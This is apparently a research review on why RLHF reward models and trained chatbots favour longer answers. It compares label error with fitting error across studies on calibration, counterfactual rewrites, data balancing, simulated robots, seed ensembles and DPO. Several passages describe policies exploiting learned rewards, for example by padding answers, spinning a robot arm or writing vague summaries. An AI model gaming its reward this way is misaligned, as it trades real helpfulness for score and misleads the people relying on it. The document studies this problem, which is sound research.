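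We can tell exaggeration from ordinary bad luck by checking how often the confident predictions fail. A calibrated model with a gap of 1 between two answers should be right 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula, so pairs with a confidence of +1 should outnumber pairs with a confidence of −1 by about 2.7 to 1. Singhal and colleagues say that confidence on WebGPT looks symmetric around zero. If that symmetry holds far from zero, the model made too many confident mistakes. But most WebGPT pairs are very close to zero, where even a calibrated model would be right only slightly more often than wrong.

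One reason to suspect real exaggeration is that the model had already trained on the correct label for each of these pairs several times, which should have made its mistakes less confident. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) suggests why some of these mistakes persist. It compares how well a reward model predicts a pair it trained on with how well it predicts the same pair after training only on others. Training on the pair seems to have made little difference when the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, but more when it was much shorter, so the model apparently had to memorise those pairs as exceptions.

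The same paper finds that reward models follow people's preferences quite closely when comparing language models rather than individual answers. It ranked the 21 language models in PRISM by their average reward model scores and again by participants' average ratings, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. This supports the view that reward models fit their ratings faithfully, but it is little evidence about length, because a reward model could rank the 21 models correctly and still overvalue a longer answer from any one of them.

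Singhal and colleagues suspect that length bias becomes strong when a reward model can't learn clear features from most of its data. This would not be failed concept attachment, because a network that couldn't distinguish better WebGPT answers from worse ones had no usable concept that the reward could have failed to attach to. A larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama model was only slightly more accurate, so network size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Balancing the data by length didn't remove the strong correlation between reward and length on RLCD either, although the model was fairly accurate there. The lack of clear features therefore explains the WebGPT result better than the RLCD one.

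### Taking the length term away

If a reward model gives length too much weight, removing some of that weight should improve its predictions. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried this without retraining the model. They assumed that a score is the sum of a corrected reward and a term that depends only on length. They estimated the length term by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of answers of different lengths, then subtracted the curve's value from each answer's score.

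They applied this correction to 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is supposed to be better. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average. One model gained 9.22 points, and the largest loss was 1.02 points. The models that had favoured length most tended to gain most. A simpler correction, which subtracted a fixed amount for every character, raised accuracy by 2.18 points on average.

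Most of these reward models therefore gave length more weight than was useful on RewardBench. But RewardBench's labels don't come from the raters whose choices the models learned from. Some of its pairs are deliberately difficult, and the answer that looks more impressive may be the wrong one. The correction also assumes that longer answers are no better than shorter ones on average. The test thus compares g with something closer to b\* than to b, so the improvement could come from removing label error, fitting error or both.

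Huang and colleagues also had eight reward models rank 184 language models by their answers. Correcting for length brought these rankings closer to human preferences. But again, those were not the preferences of the people who labelled the reward models' training data.

### Changing only the length

Experiments that edit answers can measure g more directly than a correlation can. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the double-rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues later used for their counterfactual pairs. Reber and colleagues were worried about comparisons that just subtract the average score of short answers from the average score of long ones. If the long answers are also better, a researcher who does this will mistake some of the effect of quality for an effect of length.

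They demonstrated the problem using a network that judges whether a film review is positive, whose output should depend little on length. They selected reviews so that the long ones were more often positive. The naive comparison then showed a strong effect of length, which grew as they strengthened the link between length and positive reviews. The estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero throughout.

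A single rewrite would not have been enough, because GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes even when instructed to change only one feature.

Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found a much larger length effect with the naive comparison than with double rewriting. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This is a good reason not to treat Singhal and colleagues' correlations as estimates of g. But Reber and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the rewrites, and even a small length weight in a reward model could be larger than its raters'.

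#### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added human judgements. To test length, they had GPT-4o answer 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then lengthened each answer and shortened the longer version, with instructions to change nothing else. Four reward models scored both rewrites, and three people judged each pair.

The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while a majority of human raters preferred it in only 33.7% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this compares only the sizes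 of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs. These averages are a poor guide to length because the gap between people and models varied a lot from feature to feature.

The length result is less certain than it looks. Eleven of the 100 pairs produced no majority, and the majority chose the longer answer in 30 of the other 89 (33.7%). The raters' agreement score on those 89 pairs was 71.9%, where a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, or slightly less if some of them declared ties. So the raters hardly agreed about which pairs deserved the longer answer, though they leaned towards the shorter one overall. If every pair were alike, each rater would have to choose the longer answer about 39% of the time for the majority to choose it 33.7% of the time.

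The models' 60.1% also counts every win equally, however small the margin, so their average preference may have been weak. But counting wins equally can't explain why the models tended to prefer longer answers when people tended to prefer shorter ones.

People may also have been reacting to something other than length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair, the shorter version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds some information, such as how many minutes to exercise each day, but it also turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification through resistance training". A rater could reject it for being pompous. Double rewriting can't remove this problem, because it cancels only the changes GPT-4o makes both when lengthening an answer and when shortening one, and GPT-4o tends to add pompous phrases when lengthening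 and remove them when shortening. The reward models may therefore have been worse than people at detecting bad prose, without giving length itself more weight.

These raters had to justify their choices in writing, which may also have moved them from b towards b\*. If so, part of the gap is label error.

### Who labelled the training data?

The largest problem with using this gap as evidence of fitting error is that the reward models hadn't learned from these raters' labels, and most of the labels they had learned from weren't made by humans. All four had trained on a collection described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The collection's first version contained 81,973 pairs. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, had labelled 59,539 of them (73%), and GPT-4 another 8,504 (10%).

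Liu and colleagues list the other 13,930 pairs as labelled by people, but this is misleading for the 6,709 pairs, about half, that come from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix. They used the training part of that dataset. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains that GPT-4 labelled the responses that open models had written for this part. People then checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the question. Liu and colleagues turned the data into preference pairs by preferring refusals for harmful prompts and answers for harmless ones. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their own reward model already got right.

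That leaves 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the collection, from a dataset called HelpSteer2, in which people rated answers for helpfulness and several other qualities, including verbosity. The four reward models used a second version of the collection, from which Liu and colleagues had removed some machine-labelled pairs that overlapped with RewardBench. That version has about 77,000 pairs, and the human-rated share is still about 9%.

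This affects Bharadwaj and colleagues' analysis of the training data, which examined 2,500 pairs from this collection and described the choices as human. If the sample was representative, people had made only about 230 of those choices. The 65.5% preference for lists and the 54.4% preference for jargon are therefore mostly the preferences of ArmoRM and GPT-4. The reward models match the labels closely on lists, and this could still be faithful fitting, but mainly to the preferences of other networks.

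Machine labels could also strengthen a preference for length. For each prompt in its part of the collection, ArmoRM scored five answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected ones. Suppose ArmoRM gives the padded answer about Jupiter just 0.01 points more than the concise one. People with such a weak preference would split almost evenly, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn that the preference was weak. But ArmoRM's labels would favor the padded answer every time. Because each label records only which answer scored higher, a new reward model could fit ArmoRM's labels accurately and still give length more weight than ArmoRM does.

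Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from a small Llama model than to answers from much larger ones. They suspected a bias in its ratings, so they subtracted a fixed amount from the small model's scores before selecting pairs. The preferences of the automatic judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, also differed from people's, and length was one of the two features where they differed most. If the models that labelled the training data had similar preferences, reward models that fit those labels accurately would favour longer answers more than people do.

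One finding from Bharadwaj and colleagues does point to fitting error. They report that the correlation between length and the label was largely the same in the training sample as in human judgements of the edited pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. If the training labels also favoured shorter answers, an accurate fit to them shouldn't have produced a preference for longer ones.

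However, a raw correlation can hide a preference for longer answers. About a tenth of the collection comes from a dataset designed to reduce bias, in which the rejected answers look well written but contain errors. If those flawed answers were often long, length would appear to count against an answer in the raw figures, even if the labels favoured the longer of two otherwise equally good answers. This seems possible, but checking it would require comparing training pairs of similar quality.

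Having ArmoRM score the same 89 edited pairs could settle much of this. If it also preferred the longer version about 60% of the time, the four reward models probably learned their preference from it. If it mostly preferred the shorter version, as people did, the result would be much harder to explain under the fitting view. Even in the first case, ArmoRM might have exaggerated the labels in its own training data, in which case the label error for the newer reward models would have begun as a fitting error in ArmoRM.

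Newer reward models also make it harder to generalise from these results, since Fein and colleagues found that several of them penalise verbosity. The WebGPT model remains the best candidate for a network that exaggerates a human preference for length, because its training labels came from people comparing answers. Researchers could check its calibration by grouping new pairs by how much longer one answer is, then comparing the model's average predicted win rate for the longer answer in each group with the rate at which people chose it. If the model predicted 65% in a group where people chose the longer answer 58% of the time, it would be exaggerating their preference.

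## Does length bias go away when the labels are corrected?

If flawed labels cause length bias, correcting them should remove it. The available experiments use easier substitutes for the choices raters would make on reflection. Researchers delete pairs until length no longer predicts the label, add edited pairs, or use artificial tasks where they know the correct labels. Most of these methods change more than the raters' mistakes, so their results are harder to interpret.

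Even a successful correction can look like a failure, because researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy against the uncorrected labels. In the test pairs that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) took from Anthropic's preference data, the chosen answer was longer 58% of the time. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would therefore be 58% accurate. Removing length bias takes away the accuracy a model gained by favoring longer answers, so a slight fall doesn't mean that the model has become a worse judge, though a large fall is more worrying.

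### Deleting pairs until length predicts nothing

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by length. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, then deleted pairs at random within each group until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one.

They also tried keeping the original pairs and adding new ones. In each new pair, an answer that had lost its original comparison counted as better than a winning answer to a different prompt. For example, a mediocre answer about Jupiter would beat an excellent answer about tax returns. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy, then the correlation between reward and length.

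| Dataset | Original pairs | Balanced by length | With off-topic pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack | 70%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero, but it also left the reward model with an accuracy close to 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve. This result therefore doesn't show whether a model that can judge answers stops rewarding length once length no longer helps it predict the ratings.

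Stack is more informative, because the balanced model still predicted 61.9% of the labels without favouring longer answers. A policy trained on it wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the standard policy and 203 before reinforcement learning. Simulated raters preferred its answers 57% of the time over those of the standard policy, though some of the standard policy's answers may have been cut short because it was writing close to the length limit. Both explanations predict this result, since balancing removes both the shortcut and any preference for length in the labels.

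Balancing can also overcorrect. Suppose raters judge perfectly, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time because it is better. To even the split, a researcher has to delete a third of the longer answers' wins. Among pairs of equal quality, where the raters had split evenly, the longer answer now wins only 40% of the time. A reward model that fitted these labels accurately would penalise length, although the raters never did. This may be why the Stack policy wrote less after training than before.

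RLCD looks like the best evidence against blaming the data, since the correlation with length hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the bias may be harder to eliminate in RLCD. But they measured the correlation on sets of eight replies to the same prompt, which they didn't balance for length. RLCD's worse replies were written to instructions such as to be unhelpful, so a network could learn to recognise a curt or evasive tone without using length, and the curt replies among the eight would still tend to be short. Scoring two versions of a reply that differ only in length would distinguish a response to tone from a real length bias.

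I think the off-topic pairs are more informative than the balancing, even though Singhal and colleagues didn't design them to target length. The training data still included all the original labels, yet the correlation with length fell on every dataset, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The original labels were therefore compatible with a reward that followed length much less closely. By the rough formula applied earlier to these datasets, calibrated models with these accuracies would have correlations of about 0.46, 0.42 and 0.44. The measured correlations are slightly lower on all three datasets, so the models no longer appeared to exaggerate length.

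This suggests that part of the original bias was fitting error. But losing answers tend to be shorter than winning ones, so the added labels were probably biased towards short answers.

### Adding edited pairs

Counterfactual augmentation adds training pairs in which a researcher has changed one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, while the label still favoured the original chosen answer. For length, this produces pairs in which a good answer is preferred to a padded version of a worse one. They mixed these with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and trained their reward models further on the combined data.

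Across the five features, the models' rate of disagreement with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, or about three of the 89 length pairs with a majority verdict. The raters had barely agreed with each other on those pairs, so even an excellent reward model might not have matched the majority much more often.

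Before the extra training, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often than people did. The new training pairs penalised both features anyway, and the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. We would expect this if the models fit their labels accurately, but it also means that a fall in length bias after such training doesn't necessarily show that the new labels were right.

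Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to avoid teaching a simple dislike of length. They took 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and had GPT-4o-mini write longer or shorter versions of each answer with the same meaning. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of these rewrites reversed a reference reward model's choice, and about 47% of pairs met this test.

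For a biased pair, they rewrote the winner to match the loser's length and labelled the original loser as better. They also added pairs in which an answer was labelled better than a less accurate or less informative version of itself. The two answers in every new pair were about equally long, so length could hardly help predict the label.

Kim and colleagues then tested reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with people only 24.9% of the time. After training on the new pairs, it agreed 49.3% of the time, so its preference for longer answers had apparently gone. A reward model trained from scratch on the new pairs agreed 50.8% of the time.

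Retraining may also have removed much of the model's other judgement. Guessing gives 50% on RewardBench, and the retrained model's accuracy moved towards that figure in every category. It fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on ordinary chat and rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety questions. A model that picked answers at random would show the same pattern.

The policy trained on the retrained reward model did better than these figures suggest. Its answers were little more than half as long as those of a policy trained on the original reward model, and its win rate against a Llama 2 chatbot rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. When the automatic judge's verdicts were adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain this, because a policy trained with another correction method, ODIN, wrote even shorter answers and won only 11.3% of the time. The retrained reward model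 must have rewarded something useful in the policy's answers that the benchmarks didn't detect.

Kim and colleagues also trained the original reward model on the same new pairs with LoRA, a lighter method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of adjustments. The model's agreement with people on the Chatbot Arena pairs stayed at 24.8%. Labels on equally long answers provide little signal for changing an existing length weight, so the training method can affect whether the old bias remains. Neutral new labels may therefore be enough to prevent length bias in a fresh reward model but not to remove it from an old one.

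Kim and colleagues inferred from the reference model's reversals that a choice was mistaken, without having a person relabel anything. But a shortened answer might be rightly rejected if it had left out something useful.

### How few labels it takes

Cleaning most of a dataset may not be enough. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a collection that GPT-4 had rated. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for the formatting, always labelling the formatted version as better. A reward model trained without these additions preferred the list version in 51% of 200 test pairs. This rose to 71.5% when the additions made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, the preference rose from 57.5% without additions to 88% at 0.7%. The full collection had 71,600 pairs before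 the removals, so 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs.

A faithful learner would do much the same, even though this looks like a network relying on a superficial feature. The added pairs were the only evidence about formatting in the training data, and the list was preferred in all of them. If every rater who compared a list with the same text in prose chose the list, it is reasonable to predict that the next rater will too.

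Length differs from lists because almost every pair in an ordinary dataset contains some evidence about it. A few hundred labels favouring padding would be outnumbered by tens of thousands of others, some of which favour the shorter answer. So we shouldn't infer from the result for lists that a dataset with 1% bad labels could produce a strong length bias.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the 57.5% for bold text as a bias that remained after they had deleted every example of it. If so, it must have come from another source, perhaps the chatbot they started from, which already wrote a lot of bold text. But with 200 test pairs, 57.5% is only just distinguishable from 50%. In another experiment, deleting the formatted pairs reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 49% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.5%.

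Those deletions removed 57% of the training pairs and lowered accuracy in every RewardBench category by about 4 to 8 points. Researchers could not do the same for length, because deleting every pair in which one answer was longer would leave few pairs.

### Correct labels and a wrong reward

Human ratings may still contain a few mistakes after correction. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by using simulated robots whose true reward was known. They computed the labels from that reward, so the labels contained no errors (b = b\*). In the main experiment, each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons and received all the information needed to work out the true reward.

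| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement had been slightly correlated with success in the training examples, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The policy spun much faster than any robot in those examples and collected a large reward. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly every example. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth, and the policy moved it towards the back of the person's head. Poor policy training wasn't the cause, because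 the learned rewards scored these failures above the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward.

Correct labels are therefore not always enough. The data still contributed to these failures, because they contained too few examples of fast spinning or of spoons behind heads. The failures are more like CoinRun than like errors caused by raters who prefer padding. A small weight on length could cause similar trouble if a policy wrote answers far longer than any that raters had compared.

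Tien and colleagues then varied the reward model's inputs. Removing irrelevant ones, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the robot's performance on the reaching task. When they hid the food from the reward model in a separate version of the feeding task, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A reward model that can't check whether an answer is true may likewise put too much weight on the features it can detect.

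The itch-scratching task is especially relevant to concept attachment. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not help, but performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added one input recording whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network could have computed this from its other inputs, but it hadn't learned to. Once the concept was available in a simple form, training attached the reward to it. That is encouraging for language models, which may acquire a usable concept of a good answer during pretraining. Tien and colleagues' networks had just two small hidden layers and no pretraining, so they are a poor guide to how often today's reward models would fail.

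#### Adding noise to the labels

In other experiments, Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect rater and compared them with a perfect one. The first chose with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, the second gave slightly less weight to earlier parts of an attempt, the third skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, and the fourth gave the wrong label 10% of the time. Policies did much worse with noisy labels, even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. With two of the four kinds of rater, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

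Only the rater who gave less weight to earlier parts made a predictable error comparable to a taste for length. Random mistakes should average out with enough data, so they probably did harm by making it harder for the network to rule out a wrong reward. Careless raters might therefore increase the weight a reward model puts on length even if their mistakes have nothing to do with length, and better labels could then reduce both label error and fitting error.

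### Errors that change with the random seed

Another way to find out what the labels determine is to train many reward models on the same labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, a family of language models from Google. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained each copy as a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size.

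The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the middle-sized models had an average accuracy of 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models also disagreed more about answers from a policy trained using one of them, especially when the drift penalty was weak.

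Errors that vary in this way can't come from the labels alone, because all 25 models were trained on the same labels. Several rewards fit those labels, and which one a network learned depended on chance. Different pretraining seeds caused more disagreement than different fine-tuning seeds, so what a network learned in pretraining affected which reward it later learned from the labels.

Averaging the scores of several reward models can cancel errors of this kind. With the largest models, the best of a set of summaries beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, and 90% of the time when five models with different pretraining seeds chose it together. (A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries.)

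Averaging the group's scores didn't cancel the bias toward length. Every reward model in the group led its policy to write longer summaries, and training on the average score doubled their length, although the summaries people preferred in the training data were only slightly longer than those they rejected. This shared error could come from the labels or from a bias common to the networks, which all had the same design and source of pretraining text. The doubling also doesn't require the reward models to have exaggerated people's preference for length, since a policy can exploit even a small preference until something stops it.

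If the faithful-fitting view is right, different seeds should give nearly the same length weight, and this result is consistent with that. But Eisenstein and colleagues didn't measure the weights, and five policies could all become wordier even if the length weights behind them differed.

The direction of the change depended on the task. When the reward models had been trained to judge whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, every policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so this was a sensible way to earn the reward. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these networks favour length whatever their training. The labels covered only factual consistency, not whether a summary was informative, so even perfectly accurate labels would have rewarded saying too little.

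The share of chatbot answers containing lists rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with their average. In the training data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. Those labels show no visible preference for lists, so a bias in the networks is more plausible here than it is for length. But equal shares can hide a preference among answers of similar quality, and chance seems to have played some part, since the rise was that large with only three of the five models.

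### When another bias takes over

Correcting only for length may worsen other problems. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that, at its stronger setting, cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, nor did the model's tendency to give in to a user who disagreed with it. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

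They call this reward bias substitution, and they prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't detect it. The proof keeps the reward model and the test answers the same and changes only the policy's starting point. Depending on that starting point, the same correction can succeed, make another bias worse or lower the true reward.

Their second proof, however, shows that a tester can distinguish these outcomes by also examining the answers that policies write before and after the correction, if the tester can measure the true reward and the other relevant biases. In practice, they recommend training at least two different starting models for a short time, or having the corrected reward model pick the best of several answers. The tester should then track length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to establish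 that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the correction by Huang and colleagues, which subtracts an estimated length effect from each score. Across all answers, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But this near-zero average concealed opposite length preferences among answers to the same prompt. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers to general questions, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either longer or shorter answers before. All five favoured longer answers to maths problems.

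Singhal and colleagues' earlier results contain a simpler example of the same gap. Adding off-topic pairs to RLCD reduced the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy trained with that reward model wrote 112 tokens on average, compared with 94 for the standard policy.

Lamparth and colleagues' main demonstration used a penalty on the reward, so it doesn't show what corrected labels would do. If labels reflected what raters would choose on full reflection, they should correct a misplaced taste for both confidence and length, leaving less for the policy to exploit. Labels corrected only for length would leave the taste for confidence in place. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried correcting several biases at once, and their reward models improved on length, jargon and vagueness without losing overall accuracy. They didn't report training a policy on the corrected models,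 the step where a substitute bias would be most likely to appear.

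## How much of the extra length comes from the training algorithm?

Engineers can train two chatbots against the same reward model and end up with one that is terse and one that rambles. Some training algorithms also change the length of answers even when nobody has expressed a preference about length. Part of a chatbot's wordiness may therefore come from the training algorithm rather than from its raters or reward model.

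### Why a mild preference can produce very long answers

Suppose a reward model copies its raters exactly, so that g equals b, and the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve. Let z be an answer's distance from the average length in standard deviations. Here g is the score added by one extra standard deviation of length, rather than by ten extra words. At g = 0.3, raters choose an answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival 57% of the time.

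The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. For length, this gives

e^(−z²/2) · e^(gz/β) = constant · e^(−(z − g/β)²/2)

The right-hand side is the original bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to g/β. At a β of 0.04, the average length rises by 0.3 / 0.04 = 7.5 standard deviations. If the starting model's answers averaged 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 30, the ideal policy's answers would average 325 tokens. Even raters who chose the longer answer only 51% of the time would raise the average by one standard deviation.

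The raters judged which of two ordinary answers was better, and the policy kept moving in the direction they preferred until the penalty stopped it. Nothing in this example exaggerates their preference, and the result would be the same if people endorsed that preference on full reflection, with b\* also at 0.3.

The example is invented, and real training stops far short of the ideal. The starting model would write an answer 7.5 standard deviations longer than its average only about three times in 100 trillion, and Singhal and colleagues trained their policies for just 150 to 200 steps. Still, a chatbot can end up writing answers twice as long as the ones its raters preferred, even if the reward model doesn't exaggerate their preferences.

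### One reward model, several lengths

Singhal and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Both increases were proportionally larger than the one on Stack.

To find the source of the higher rewards, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so features other than length accounted for about 2% of the gain. They accounted for 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the starting model's. When the researchers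 raised β to 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

Even 15% is less than we would expect from the reward model alone. In the bell-curve example, each feature's share of the ideal policy's reward gain equals its share of the variation in reward. The WebGPT reward model's correlation with length was 0.72, so length would account for 52% of the gain (0.72 squared) and other features for 48%. The same rough calculation, which is not Singhal and colleagues' own, gives other features 55% on RLCD and 70% on Stack. In all three cases, their actual share was smaller.

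Length is probably easier for a policy to change than other features of a response, just as it is easier for a reward model to learn, because adding a sentence raises the score on almost every prompt. If so, training the policy adds a bias towards length on top of any bias in the reward.

Singhal and colleagues also varied the training while keeping the WebGPT reward model fixed. In the table, a win rate below 50% means simulated judges preferred the standard policy.

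| WebGPT policy | Average tokens | Wins against the standard policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 42% |
| Standard PPO, β = 0.04 | 230 | 50% |
| Stronger drift penalty, β = 0.12 | 120 | 45% |
| Rewards rescaled in each batch | 128 | 49% |
| Long answers left out of training | 127 | 48% |

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed 102 of the 130 extra tokens and barely lowered simulated preference. The labels and the reward model were the same, so most of the extra length depended on the training settings. Changing the settings had less effect on length in the other datasets. On RLCD, the stronger drift penalty left answers slightly longer than before.

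A limit on length may also have contributed. Singhal and colleagues cut WebGPT answers off at 156 tokens during training but allowed 256 when they tested the policy. A policy that often reaches the limit gets little training in ending its answers, which may be one reason its test answers averaged 230 tokens.

PPO doesn't lengthen answers with every reward, though. The policy's answers did not get longer with Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness reward model, which favoured short answers.

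#### Rewarding nothing but length

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens. Simulated judges preferred the length-only policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. With 500 test prompts, a gap of two points could easily be chance. The two policies also did about equally well on the other two datasets.

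The judges were OpenAI models prompted to imitate human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may favour length. But length can't fully explain the wins. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a higher average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Without a drift penalty, the length-only policy averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so a policy rewarded for length has to write something descriptive.

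The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the learned reward reflected a concept of a good answer. A reward without such a concept scored equally well with these judges, so their verdicts couldn't show whether the learned reward had one.

### Direct preference optimisation

Because direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, it treats the policy's own change as the reward:

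r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Training then raises this implicit reward for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the sum grows by about 0.5 for a 50-token answer and by about 5 for a 500-token one. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, concludes that the gap between two answers' rewards partly reflects their lengths, and averages over tokens instead of summing.

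Summing doesn't by itself favour long answers, because training can open an equally large gap by making the tokens of a long rejected answer less likely. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the two cases differ. A long answer usually has a lower probability, so when raters chose it, training tends to make it more likely. When they rejected it, training suppresses it without necessarily making the short answer more likely. This may be part of the explanation, but the loss depends only on the ratio of each answer's probability to its probability under the starting model, and that ratio starts at 1 for answers of any length.

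In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured how much DPO lengthens answers. Preferred answers were only 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. The DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a weaker drift penalty made them even longer, as the bell-curve example predicts.

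Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the policy exploits an error outside the range of its training data. However, some of that correlation comes from how the reward is calculated. A policy's own tokens are on average more likely under the policy than under the starting model, so the implicit reward, which is summed over tokens, tends to grow with length whether or not the policy has learned to favor longer answers.

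Their record of one training run gives stronger evidence. Answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The policy's win rate peaked at that point, and afterward only its answer length and its drift from the starting model kept increasing. A version with a length penalty improved steadily and ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. The policy apparently learned to write more before it learned anything subtler, although the judge was GPT-4, which itself tends to favor longer answers.

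#### Equal preferences, unequal effects

If the labels alone determined what a policy learned, two features that raters favoured equally should change it by similar amounts. The data in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) allow this comparison. In 30,847 judgements by 227 people, an answer at least 50% longer than its rival won about 73% of the time, and so did a formatted answer against an unformatted one.

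DPO increased length much more than formatting. It lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens but raised the share with formatting only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. A larger model's answers grew by 68 tokens and gained hardly any formatting. Something other than the raters' overall lean must have caused the difference, possibly DPO's sum over tokens. The comparison is slightly uneven because Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the formatting figure for length, which removes any formatting that came with the extra text.

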